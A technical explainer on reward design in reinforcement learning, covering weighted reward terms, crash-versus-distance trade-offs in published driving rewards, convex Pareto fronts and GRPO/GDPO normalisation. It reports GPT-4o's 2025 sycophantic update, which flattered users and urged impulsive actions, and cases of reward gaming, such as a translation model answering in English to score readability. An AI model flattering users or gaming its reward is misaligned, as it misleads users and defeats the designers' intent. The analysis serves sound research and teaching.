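The relative weight of two terms matters only when they favor different behavior. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025), which trains simulated arms to point at and track targets, varied the weight on distance over three orders of magnitude and found hardly any difference as long as the reward had no effort term. When the reward included one, weighting effort too heavily made the arm fail the task.

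Discounting changes the trade-off between an early gain and a later penalty. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox calculates this effect for a driving program that takes ten steps per second. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward keeps 10% of its value after 22.9 seconds and 1% after 45.8. The crash penalty of 100 therefore counts for about 1 if the crash is 46 seconds away, so earning one extra point now would offset a crash that is certain to happen then. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward falls to 1% of its value after 4.4 seconds. For any task that ends, Knox recommends defining the problem without a discount, even if the learning algorithm uses one internally.

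Algorithms can also alter the rewards. If an algorithm clips every reward to between −1 and 1, a crash penalty of a million becomes a penalty of 1. Normalising rewards by group statistics, as GRPO does, can cancel the effect of a weight in less obvious ways.

Terms may also overlap. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, give the example of a reward with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs. If the average crash incurs a penalty of 100 from the first term and 50 from the second, the total penalty is 150, and the indifference point moves from 100 to 150 kilometres. Deleting the collision penalty would leave out injuries to people, and deleting the repair penalty would leave out wear. They suggest separating out the shared part and counting it once. Many terms in driving rewards could overlap in this way. *A Comprehensive Review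 of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists penalties for following too closely, for a short time to collision and for nearness to obstacles, and a bonus for every step without a collision.

### What published driving rewards would accept

Knox and colleagues then examined the rewards in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They took every such paper they found at the leading robotics and machine learning venues and added some from respected driving venues. They arbitrarily picked 10 for close study, wrote to the researchers for missing details, and then applied eight checks. A reward that fails any of the first four has a fault, while failing any of the others is only a warning.

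| Check | What it looks for | Result in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Hints about how to drive, with no guarantee that they are harmless | 13 of 19 used hints; none of the 8 studied closely offered a guarantee |
| 2. Preference order | Two trips that people would rank one way and the reward ranks the other | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
| 3. Indifference point | A level of risk that people would reject | The other 2 of 9 failed |
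| 4. Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour that raises the return | No blatant case; one racing car hugged the centre of the track |
| 5. Missing attributes | Outcomes that no term measures | Examples, no count |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | Examples, no count |
| 7. Trial and error | Tuning the reward until the agent behaves | All 8 whose researchers described their process |
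| 8. Incomplete description | An unstated reward, discount, time step or ending | 9 of 10 |

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that never leaves its parking space with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Surely everyone prefers the parked car. The check applied to 9 of the 10 rewards, because the other was for a task without collisions. A reward by Chen and colleagues, for example, reverses the preference. It gives up to 5 points for speed ten times a second and subtracts 10 for a collision, so a crash cancels about what the car gains in a fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues estimate that crashing halfway returns 601.5 and staying parked returns −50.

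The two rewards that put the parked car first needed a finer test. Let $p$ be the probability of a successful trip at which driving and parking are equally good:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}.$$

At that point each crash comes with $p/(1-p)$ complete trips, plus the half trip that ended in the crash. If a trip is $L$ kilometres long, the car therefore drives

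$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{2}\right) L$$

kilometres per crash. The reward of +1 and −100 gives 100 kilometres by this formula too, for any trip shorter than 200. On a longer trip, half the journey earns more than the crash costs, and the reward fails the second check as well.

Isele and colleagues' reward for crossing an intersection, for example, gives −0.01 per 0.2-second step, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume a 20-metre path that takes 4 seconds, with a time limit of 20 seconds.

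| Outcome | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Gets across | 1 − 20 × 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Crashes halfway | −10 − 10 × 0.01 | −10.1 |
| Stays put until time runs out | −100 × 0.01 | −1.0 |

So $p = 9.1/10.9 = 0.835$, which means the car crashes in about one of every six crossings and drives 0.11 kilometres per crash. Setting the value of staying put to 0, as if the car had never left the garage, raises the distance only to 0.26 kilometres. These distances aren't quite comparable with ordinary driving, because an intersection is more dangerous than an average stretch of road, but one crash in six crossings is clearly too many even without that comparison.

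The most cautious of the nine rewards came from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds. Its indifference point was 1.02 kilometres per crash, based on the crash return of about −2,342 given by the reward's own formula rather than the −515.71 printed in the appendix. For comparison, Knox and colleagues used the AAA Foundation's crash rates and an estimate that drivers over the legal alcohol limit have 37 times the risk.

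| Driver or reward | Kilometres per crash |
|---|---|
| US drivers aged 50–59 | 511,000 |
| US drivers aged 16–17 | 112,000 |
| The same teenagers, drunk | 3,000 |
| LeTS-Drive's reward | 1.02 |
| Isele and colleagues' reward | 0.11 |

They write that a car could crash 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers and still be acceptable under LeTS-Drive's reward, but their own inputs give a ratio closer to 3,000.

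These numbers don't predict how the trained cars drove. Under all of these rewards, a safe arrival still scores higher than a crash, so a car that could avoid crashes without giving anything up should do so. The exchange rate matters when safety means sacrificing something, such as speed, or when the only safe choice is to stay put. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where Knox and colleagues agree that real safety standards don't apply.

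A more serious defence of a low collision penalty is that an untrained agent crashes constantly, and with a realistic penalty it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they would still define the task with the realistic penalty and help the agent learn separately, by starting from a better policy or by gradually raising the collision weight to its true value.

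### Setting the weights on purpose

Their main advice is to write the true reward first, in terms of outcomes, and to keep any hints in a separate function with its own return. They recommend revising the true reward after watching a trained agent only if the agent's behaviour has changed the designer's mind about what the task is. Tuning the reward until the agent behaves as desired tends to fit it to one algorithm. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well a learner performed with each, and the rankings for $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 0.8$ were almost uncorrelated (0.07).

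They also suggest expressing every term in money, so that the terms can be added without weights. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Drivers in their fifties are involved in 1.25 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so assuming one death per crash, the deaths cost about 9 cents per kilometre driven. Other outcomes, such as progress toward a destination, are harder to price. A taxi that always stops halfway makes the same average progress as one that cancels half its trips, but hardly anyone would pay the same for both.

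Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, get the weights by asking people to choose between hypothetical outcomes. If someone would rather leave a fleet parked than have it crash once every 10,000 kilometres, the penalty for a crash must outweigh the reward for driving 10,000 kilometres. The method picks each question so that the answer rules out roughly half of the remaining combinations of weights. The work is purely theoretical so far. The method treats every answer as final, so one careless answer could permanently exclude the right weights.

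Checking the weights on paper, however carefully, covers only the outcomes that somebody thought to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tests systems in which a language model writes a reward, trains an agent with it and revises it, mostly by tuning the coefficients of a weighted sum. One simulated robot learned to scratch a patient's itch and earned at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward, which may well have looked sensible on paper. At one point, though, the robot pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

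Correctly working out the trade-off that a set of weights implies does not guarantee that training will follow it. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a reward with 60% of its weight on syntax produced a syntax score of 0.662, while another reward in the same experiment produced 0.926.

### A new term in GPT-4o's reward

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains such models on several reward signals, and that this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how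 the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI published no weights, and didn't say what the primary signal measured or how it combined the signals. An invented example with a weighted sum is enough to show the mechanism. Two replies to a user with a poor business plan get these scores, with a weight of 1 on the primary score throughout and 0.5 on the new one:

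| Reply | Primary score | Thumbs score | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.3 | **0.80** | 0.95 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | **1.05** |

The primary score no longer decides which reply wins, even though its weight is still 1. The candid reply is 0.2 higher on the primary score and 0.6 lower on thumbs, so any thumbs weight above one third puts the other reply ahead.

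A new term can also shift the balance among the old ones. Suppose a reward has one term for accuracy and one for helpfulness, and agreeable replies tend to score well on helpfulness. Adding a term for users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would reward agreeableness a second time. Accuracy would then have less influence relative to helpfulness, even though the ratio of their weights had not changed.

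It is unknown how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs signal. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and said that memory made the problem worse in some cases. Before release, some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and a trial with a small group of users went well. The trial's measures included thumbs ratings, so it partly measured what the new reward had trained the model to increase. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let behaviour problems block a launch.

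### A checklist for reading a reward

1. Write down the unit of each term and how often the learner receives it, then add it up over a typical episode.
2. Turn each important pair of weights into a sentence that an outsider could dispute, such as "one crash is worth 100 kilometres".
3. Estimate the return for success, for the failure you fear most and for doing nothing. Check that they come in the right order, for long episodes as well as short ones.
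4. Solve for the indifference point and compare it with a human record, a legal limit or a price.
5. For each outcome, find every term that changes with it and add up their effects. Then look for outcomes that change no term at all.
6. If a term pays for changes in a quantity, check what is left of it at the end of the episode.
7. Work out how long a reward takes to shrink to a tenth of its value, and find out whether the algorithm clips or rescales rewards.
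8. After adding a term, repeat the comparisons with pairs on which the new term and the old ones disagree.
9. Watch what the trained policy does, and look especially for harm that none of the terms would register.

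## Checking whether any fixed weights can produce the intended trade-off

The exchange rate shows which trade-off a given set of weights implies. Designers often start instead with the balance they want and need weights that would make it the best outcome, but sometimes no such weights exist.

### A line sliding across the outcomes

If we plot each achievable outcome as a point, with one objective on each axis, all points with the same weighted total $w_1x + w_2y$ lie on a straight line with slope $-w_1/w_2$. Raising the total moves the line outwards without changing its slope, and the last achievable point it touches is the best outcome under those weights. Changing the weights tilts the line, but the last point it touches is always at an outer corner or on a flat side of the set of achievable points, so no fixed weights can make an outcome inside a dent the best one.

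Suppose a designer has three policies, with returns of A = (10, 0), B = (0, 10) and C = (4, 4) on two objectives. None dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. If the first objective has weight $w$ and the second has weight $1-w$, A scores $10w$, B scores $10(1-w)$ and C scores 4. Either $w$ or $1-w$ is at least one half, so A or B always scores at least 5, and C never scores highest, whatever the weights. If C were (6, 6) instead, it would score highest for any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6.

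The line from A to B passes through (5, 5), and C lies below it. In the multi-objective literature, the policies that some weights can select are called the *convex hull*. Roijers and colleagues illustrate the difference between the hull and the front with their mine example. The owner may prefer a site with some of both minerals because it partly satisfies clients with different interests. But if the site has too little of each, no pair of prices makes it the most profitable.

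No fixed weights make run 2 in the earlier table of five training runs score highest either. It is at (0.84, 0.35), between run 1 at (0.90, 0.20) and run 3 at (0.75, 0.75). Even with the weights most favourable to it, about 0.79 on accuracy and 0.21 on brevity, run 2 scores 0.735, while runs 1 and 3 both score 0.75.

With two objectives, a team can check a target by hand. The team mixes the neighbouring runs in the proportion that matches the target on one objective, then compares the mixture with the target on the other. For example, sending 60% of prompts to run 1 and 40% to run 3 gives an accuracy of 0.84 and a brevity of 0.42, which beats run 2. With more objectives, a small linear program can search for a mixture that is at least as good as the target on every objective and better on at least one. Positive weights that select the target exist if and only if there is no such mixture.

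### Deep Sea Treasure

The standard test problem for this is Deep Sea Treasure, in which a submarine looks for treasure on the sea floor. Treasure farther away is worth more, but each step adds a penalty of 1. The version with a concave front has ten Pareto-optimal solutions, one for each treasure, and the eight in the middle lie below the straight line joining the two at the ends.

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, trained three kinds of learner on it. One used a weighted sum, and another used the Chebyshev rule, which scores an outcome by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. They trained both of these separately at each of 11 weight settings, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The third, Pareto Q-learning, uses no weights and keeps a set of undominated outcomes for every state and action. The results are averages over ten trials.

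| Method | Solutions found | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.7 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.3 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.8 |
| The true front | 10 | 801.8 |

The weighted sum yielded only the two extremes, the nearest treasure and the deepest. With discounting, their returns were (1, −1) and (18.61, −8.64), so the best policy switches from the nearest treasure to the deepest when the weight on treasure rises above about 0.30.

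Papers often summarise a front in one number using *hypervolume*, the area that a set of solutions dominates, measured from a fixed poor outcome. Here two of the ten solutions give 97% of the full hypervolume, so a high hypervolume is weak evidence that a method can find the trade-offs in the middle.

The Chebyshev result needs a different explanation, since in theory that rule can find any point on the front. Shah and Jeewa report that both the weighted sum and Chebyshev often found solutions during training and then lost them. In their other test, a larger grid world called Four-Room with three objectives, the weighted sum did better than Chebyshev. It found 12 solutions to Chebyshev's 9 according to the results table (the text gives 14 and 11), with a hypervolume of 71 against 49. The true front there is unknown, and Pareto Q-learning could not handle the number of states. Geometry explains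 why the weighted sum missed the middle of the Deep Sea Treasure front, but many misses are related to training.

### Tossing a coin between two policies

Results like these have led to a much stronger claim. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* that a weighted sum with fixed weights "provably fails to capture non-convex Pareto fronts", citing Roijers and colleagues among others. The proof requires policies to be *deterministic*, meaning that they take the same action every time in a given state.

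Suppose the designer allows policies that choose at random. A policy can then toss a coin at the start of each episode and follow A on heads and B on tails. Its average return is (5, 5), which is better than C on both objectives. With a biased coin, it can reach any other point on the line from A to B. C is then no longer on the Pareto front, so it doesn't matter that no fixed weights make it optimal.

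The same holds in general. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be how often a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. Up to a constant factor, the expected return on objective $i$ is

$$\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r_i(s,a),$$

which is linear in $\mu$. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows what follows when there are finitely many states and actions. The possible values of $\mu$ form a polytope (a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners), and its corners come from deterministic policies. The achievable returns therefore form a polytope too, with no dents. The policy needn't even remember a coin toss from the start of the episode, because one that randomises afresh in each state can reach the same averages.

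Grand-Clément also proves that the weights exist, with a neat use of linear programming. Take any outcome $R$ on the front, and look for the largest total $\sum_i R'_i$ among achievable outcomes $R'$ that are at least as good as $R$ on every objective. The answer is $R$ itself, since anything with a larger total would dominate it. Linear programming then supplies a price $\lambda_i \ge 0$ for each requirement of the form "at least as good as $R$ on objective $i$", such that $R$ still comes out best when the requirements are dropped and the total becomes

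$$\sum_i (1+\lambda_i)\,R'_i .$$

The numbers $1+\lambda_i$ are the weights, and they are all positive.

All of this was already known, and Roijers and colleagues proved most of it in their survey. They remarked, as Observation 1, that the literature had not made the consequence explicit: someone who wants a set of policies to choose from needs the whole Pareto front only when the policies must be deterministic and the preference among outcomes may be something other than a weighted sum. In every other case, the policies that weights can find are enough, provided they can be mixed. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) credits *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Herman and Yu, 2023) with proving that the set of achievable returns is convex when policies may be random. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues add that this set is a polytope, and that positive weights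 then select all the Pareto-optimal policies and no others. For deterministic policies, they give a counterexample much like A, B and C.

Shah and Jeewa list the returns of four solutions in the middle of the Pareto front for Deep Sea Treasure. For each one, a submarine that chooses at random between the nearest and the deepest treasure can collect the same average treasure with a lower average penalty.

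| Average treasure | Cost of the solution in the middle | Cost of the random mixture | Trips to the deepest treasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.62 | 2.71 | 1.27 | 4% |
| 1.96 | 4.10 | 1.42 | 5% |
| 6.78 | 7.46 | 3.51 | 33% |
| 13.71 | 8.33 | 6.51 | 72% |

*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that, for tasks judged by their long-run average, the best policy under any strictly increasing rule for combining $K$ objectives is a mixture of at most $K$ deterministic policies, so two are enough when there are two objectives.

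Sometimes a coin flip isn't needed. Roijers and colleagues adapt a 1982 example by White with a single state and three actions, which give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) at every step. A policy that alternates between the first two actions is deterministic, but it has to remember which one it took last. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its return is about (15.8, 14.2), while always taking the third action returns (10, 10).

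Every objective must also be measured in the same world. Suppose a robot must do well on both dry and icy floors but can't tell which it is on. Each action has different consequences for the two objectives. Grand-Clément shows that the set of returns can then have a dent if the policy looks only at the current state. The dent disappears if the policy may use its whole history, but finding the best policy for given weights becomes NP-hard, meaning that no fast general method is known or expected.

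### Valuing the average or each episode

The coin toss gives (5, 5) only on average. Half of the episodes end at (10, 0) and the other half at (0, 10), whereas C gives (4, 4) every time. If the designer wants a balanced result in each episode, C is the better policy.

Let $\mathbf{R}$ be the list of returns from one episode and $f$ the designer's valuation of such a list. The designer can value the average outcome, $f(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{R}])$, or average the values of the separate outcomes, $\mathbb{E}[f(\mathbf{R})]$. If $f$ is the worse of the two returns, the coin toss scores 5 by the first measure and 0 by the second, while C scores 4 by both. The two measures always agree when $f$ is a weighted sum, so no choice of weights can express a preference for balance within an episode.

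*A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) gives a small example called Space Traders. A ship carries goods to another planet and returns with the payment. On each leg it can take a slow, safe route, a direct route with a risk of pirates, or a teleporter that is instant but fails 15% of the time. The owner wants the shortest average time with at least an 88% chance of success. Of the nine deterministic policies, the one that meets this goal best takes the direct route out and the safe route back. It succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 units of time on average, but it lies in a concave part of the Pareto front, so no fixed weights make it the optimal policy.

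A mixture beats it. On 65% of trips the ship teleports out and takes the safe route home, and on the other 35% it takes the safe route both ways. The average is a 90.25% chance of success in 13.2 units of time. But the customers get quite different service: the first kind of trip succeeds 85% of the time and takes 8.5 units on average, and the second always succeeds and takes 22. Vamplew and colleagues accept that many users would rather have something more consistent. (The deterministic policy isn't free of the problem either. Its 90% is also an average, and any particular shipment either arrives or doesn't.)

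Whether the variation matters depends on who bears the consequences. A mining company that sells its output by the year can average over sites, but a patient has a treatment once, which is Vamplew and colleagues' example of a case where each outcome counts. Roijers and colleagues think that deciding someone's treatment by a coin flip may be inappropriate in any event. Grand-Clément points out that a random policy leaves part of the decision to a random number generator, which is hard to explain to the people who have to carry it out. *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) instead redefines Pareto optimality in terms of the whole distribution of returns, for uses such as self-driving cars.

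A language model can easily mix the two kinds of answer without its developers noticing. Benchmark scores are averaged over prompts, so a model that gives A-type answers to half the prompts and B-type answers to the other half scores (5, 5), even with no randomness. It appears at the same point on a chart of accuracy against length as a model whose every answer is balanced. The difference still matters to users, because each one reads only their own answers. To tell the two models apart, a team has to look at the distribution of scores for individual responses.

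### Flat edges

Qiu and colleagues' result says that weights reach every Pareto-optimal policy, but "reach" is a little generous. Once the designer allows coin tosses, the front in the example is the straight edge from A to B. With any $w$ above 0.5, the best policy is A. With any $w$ below 0.5, it is B. At exactly 0.5 every point on the edge scores 5, so (5, 5) is among the best policies and so is everything else on the edge. The training algorithm settles which one the designer gets, perhaps by accident. Qiu and colleagues make this objection themselves and prefer the Chebyshev rule partly because it can single out each point on an edge. (The tie also comes back when a designer sets a limit on one objective and finds exactly the right multiplier.)

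A KL penalty removes the tie. Take a language model that can give only two responses, which score (1, 0) and (0, 1) and are equally likely under the reference model. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy gives the first response with odds of

$$e^{(2w-1)/\beta}$$

to one. At $w = 0.5$ the model now gives each response half the time, and a larger $w$ shifts the odds smoothly. The shift is very steep, however. With $\beta = 0.04$, as in *DeepSeekMath*, the share of the first response climbs from 10% to 90% as $w$ goes from 0.456 to 0.544. With $\beta = 0.001$, as in *DeepSeek-R1*, the same climb takes place between 0.4989 and 0.5011. Hitting a particular mixture by adjusting a weight in the third decimal place is not a practical plan.

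*SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) works out the general case. It subtracts the KL penalty from every objective and shows that, under standard conditions, each choice of weights then has exactly one best policy, and varying the weights across their full range traces the entire Pareto front. The paper includes language models trained on competing rewards among the cases covered. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) uses nearly the same setup for training language models.

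Jiang and colleagues also explain that sweeps often disappoint because evenly spaced weights don't give evenly spaced outcomes. In the example with two responses and $\beta = 0.04$, eleven weights from 0 to 1 produce five models that give the first response less than 1% of the time, five that give it more than 99% of the time, and one in between. Someone looking at a plot of these results might easily conclude that the front has a gap. The method in *SURF* measures how much the outcome changes between neighbouring weights and puts more weights where it changes fastest.

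### What a trained network can reach

So far we have assumed that training finds the best policy for each set of weights. In practice, training adjusts a neural network's parameters in small steps and may stop at a worse policy. The network may also be unable to represent the best policy, or a mixture of two good ones.

The classic argument against weights is stronger outside reinforcement learning. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (Lin, Zhen and colleagues, 2019) considers one network trained on several prediction tasks. The network's parameters fix its error on each task, and choosing at random between two sets of parameters would require keeping both networks. In the paper's synthetic example with a concave front, a hundred runs with random weights failed to cover the front.

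For policies, part of the problem is the training procedure. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) reports that when simulated robots were trained, the gradients for different objectives pointed in opposing directions in 36 to 53% of training steps. Adding the advantages together before the update cancelled 60 to 65% of their size. The paper's method computes a separate PPO update for each objective, including PPO's usual limit on large changes, and applies the weights only afterwards. It also pushes the policy to behave differently when the weights differ. It found broader and better fronts than earlier methods while keeping the linear weights. Some cancellation is expected in any trade-off, and because the method limits each update separately, it no longer follows the gradient of the plain weighted sum. Still, its results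 suggest that weights could express many of the outcomes that earlier methods missed.

Which trade-offs fixed weights can find depends on the shape of the set of possible outcomes, and that set can be convex even when a model's parameters affect the outcomes in a non-convex way. Lu and colleagues argue that no single set of fixed weights can find the best trade-offs for language models, because responses are random and the parameters affect the objectives in a highly non-linear and non-convex way. Their premise is true, but it does not establish their conclusion. Suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$ and chooses A with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The returns are $(10p,\ 10-10p)$. Each is an S-shaped function of $\theta$, neither convex nor concave, but together they trace the straight line from A to B. Jiang and colleagues prove a similar result for the KL-penalised problem,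 which is non-convex in the policy and convex in the visit frequencies. The randomness that Lu and colleagues cite as part of the difficulty in fact makes the set of average outcomes convex.

Adaptive weights that eventually settle wouldn't make policies in a truly concave part of the Pareto front reachable. Once the weights stop changing, training proceeds as it would with fixed weights, and if it reaches the best policy for those weights, that policy is on the convex hull.

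A weaker version of the argument remains plausible. A network of limited size, trained for a limited time, may end up short of the Pareto front, and the path it takes may depend on how the weights change during training. That could well favour adaptive weights, as Lu and colleagues report from their experiments. This is a claim about training, so only experiments can settle it.

### Goals that no scalar reward states

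Researchers disagree more broadly about whether one number per step is enough to state any goal. Roijers and colleagues quote Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. *Reward Is Enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) goes further and proposes that maximising reward in a rich enough environment could produce the abilities we associate with intelligence, such as perception, language and social behaviour. The paper allows for several objectives, and holds that a scalar reward can represent goals such as a weighted combination of them.

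Vamplew and co-authors replied in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022). They argued that a single number can't account for some aspects of biological and artificial intelligence, and that relying on one creates unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour in powerful systems. The two papers are partly about different things. A scalar reward might well produce a very capable agent and still be a poor way for people to specify what they want from it.

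Roijers and colleagues give a more practical reason to keep the objectives separate. Choosing weights in advance means judging hypothetical trade-offs, and people find it easier to choose among real alternatives. A planner may not know how much weight to give a view that a new railway line would block, but still be able to choose between two finished plans. Weights can still be used to generate those plans.

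*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) shows that a *Markovian* reward, which depends only on the current step, can rank all policies in the same order as a goal with several objectives essentially only when that goal is itself a weighted sum. If the goal depends only on the expected returns, two policies with equal returns on every objective must get equal scores from the scalar reward. The score is therefore a function of those returns, and since the score and the returns are all linear in the visit frequencies, the function must be linear too. This rules out maximizing the lower of two average returns, or putting safety strictly first and speed second.

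However, ranking every policy correctly is a demanding standard. In the example, a designer who wants to make the worse average return as high as possible would choose (5, 5), and equal weights do make (5, 5) optimal, though tied with the rest of the edge. Another option is to enlarge the state. Roijers and colleagues describe an agent whose goal is to make the smaller of its two totals as large as possible, and whose last choice is between (4, 4) and (0, 5). It should take (4, 4) if it has collected (3, 3) so far, but (0, 5) if it has collected (5, 0). A single reward given at the end can express this goal if the state includes the running totals, but adding them can make the problem far too big to solve. A language model whose whole reply counts as one action avoids that difficulty, because the program that scores the reply can combine all of its scores in any way.

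Enlarging the state helps less with what Skalse and Abate call *modal* tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. One example is "Always be able to get back to the charger". A designer can penalise every square from which the agent can't get back, but only with a map, because which squares those are depends on how the environment works.

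## Why changing a weight may not change what a language model learns

The geometry of fixed weights assumes that training maximises the weighted sum. GRPO does not do exactly this, because converting the totals into advantages can remove part of the weighting the designer chose.

### What normalising the total removes

Suppose a model samples two responses per prompt, and each can earn two yes-or-no rewards of equal weight. If the totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.71 and the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. (This section uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of responses.) If the totals are 0 and 2, the gap and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages stay the same. Totals of 1 and 2 also give the same advantages. *GDPO*, which NVIDIA published in January 2026, uses this example to argue that GRPO is poorly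 suited to several rewards, because meeting both requirements should produce a stronger signal than meeting one.

When two responses have different total rewards, GRPO gives the higher-scoring one an advantage of +0.71 and the other −0.71, however large the difference. Larger groups preserve more information about the rewards. For example, three responses with totals of 0, 1 and 2 get advantages of −1, 0 and +1, which keep the relative spacing but not the overall scale.

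So multiplying every weight by ten changes nothing. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) points out the same property for a single reward. This is appropriate for the trade-off between objectives, which depends only on the ratios of the weights. But the KL penalty is not part of the advantage, so a designer who wants the rewards to count for more against that penalty must change $\beta$, because doubling all the weights will have no effect.

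The ratios can go missing too. Take a weight of 1 on correctness and 0.25 on keeping the answer short, and two prompts with four responses each:

| Prompt | Responses | Totals | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Two right, two wrong, all short | 1.25, 1.25, 0.25, 0.25 | +0.87, +0.87, −0.87, −0.87 |
| Second | All right, two short, two long | 1.25, 1.25, 1.00, 1.00 | +0.87, +0.87, −0.87, −0.87 |

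A long answer to the second prompt counts as heavily as a wrong answer to the first, even though the weight on length is a quarter of the weight on correctness. Cutting the length weight to 0.01 would make no difference, because only length varies in the second group, so its weight cancels.

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) shows that GRPO preserves the relative sizes of the weighted terms within a group, because it divides them all by the same number. That number differs from group to group, however. *Plan-R1* (2025), which trains a trajectory planner, describes it as a hidden weight on whole groups and warns that it can distort training when the reward scales encode priorities.

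Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents to carry out household tasks in a text simulator. Success earned 10 and failure 0, and a small hint rewarded the agent for improving its predictions of what it would observe next. Often every attempt in a group failed, so most of the variation in reward came from the hint. With the hint weighted at 0.1, 0.03 or 0.01, agents ended with success rates of 1% or less because they had learned to stay where everything was predictable. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored success to the level of agents trained without the hint.

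### Normalising each reward separately

A term can also lose its influence by varying less than the others. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into easy Japanese, with a reward that added an accuracy score to a readability score. GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 and lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model replied in simple English instead of Japanese and scored 0.99 for Japanese readability.

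To fix this, they divide each reward by its own standard deviation in the group before adding the rewards together. This gave an accuracy of 0.66 and a readability of 0.69. A separate language model acting as judge chose these translations over those of the original model 69% of the time, compared with 36% for GRPO's translations.

GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) builds on the same idea and adds weights and a final rescaling:

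1. For each prompt and each reward $r_k$, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Multiply the results by the weights and add them up:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\operatorname{mean}(r_k)}{\operatorname{std}(r_k)}.$$

3. Over all the responses in the training batch, subtract the mean of these sums and divide by their standard deviation.

The third step stops the advantages from growing as designers add rewards. Without it, some of NVIDIA's runs failed to converge.

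In the example with two responses, a response that wins on one reward now gets +0.71 after the second step, and one that wins on both gets +1.41. *GDPO* also describes three responses that each total 1, two by earning only the first reward and one by earning only the second. With equal weights, GRPO and GDPO both give all three an advantage of zero, although the paper says that GDPO would not. Under GDPO, the first reward contributes 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15, and the second contributes the opposite amounts, so they cancel.

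It is also not obvious that zero is wrong. A designer who gives two rewards equal weight has decided that a response earning only the first is as good as a response earning only the second. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove in *BalCapRL* that, for continuous scores, GRPO can't distinguish responses with equal totals, and they count this as a defect. But a weighted sum is meant to treat such responses alike. The better argument for GDPO is that it stops a reward from dominating merely because its numbers vary more.

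### GDPO against GRPO

NVIDIA's first experiment trained two Qwen2.5-Instruct models to call outside tools. Training ran for 100 steps on 4,000 examples, with four responses per prompt. One reward was 1 for the right format and 0 otherwise, and the other scored the correctness of the calls from −3 to 3. The table shows each method's results on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, averaged over five training runs.

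| Model | Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B | GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B | Before training | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

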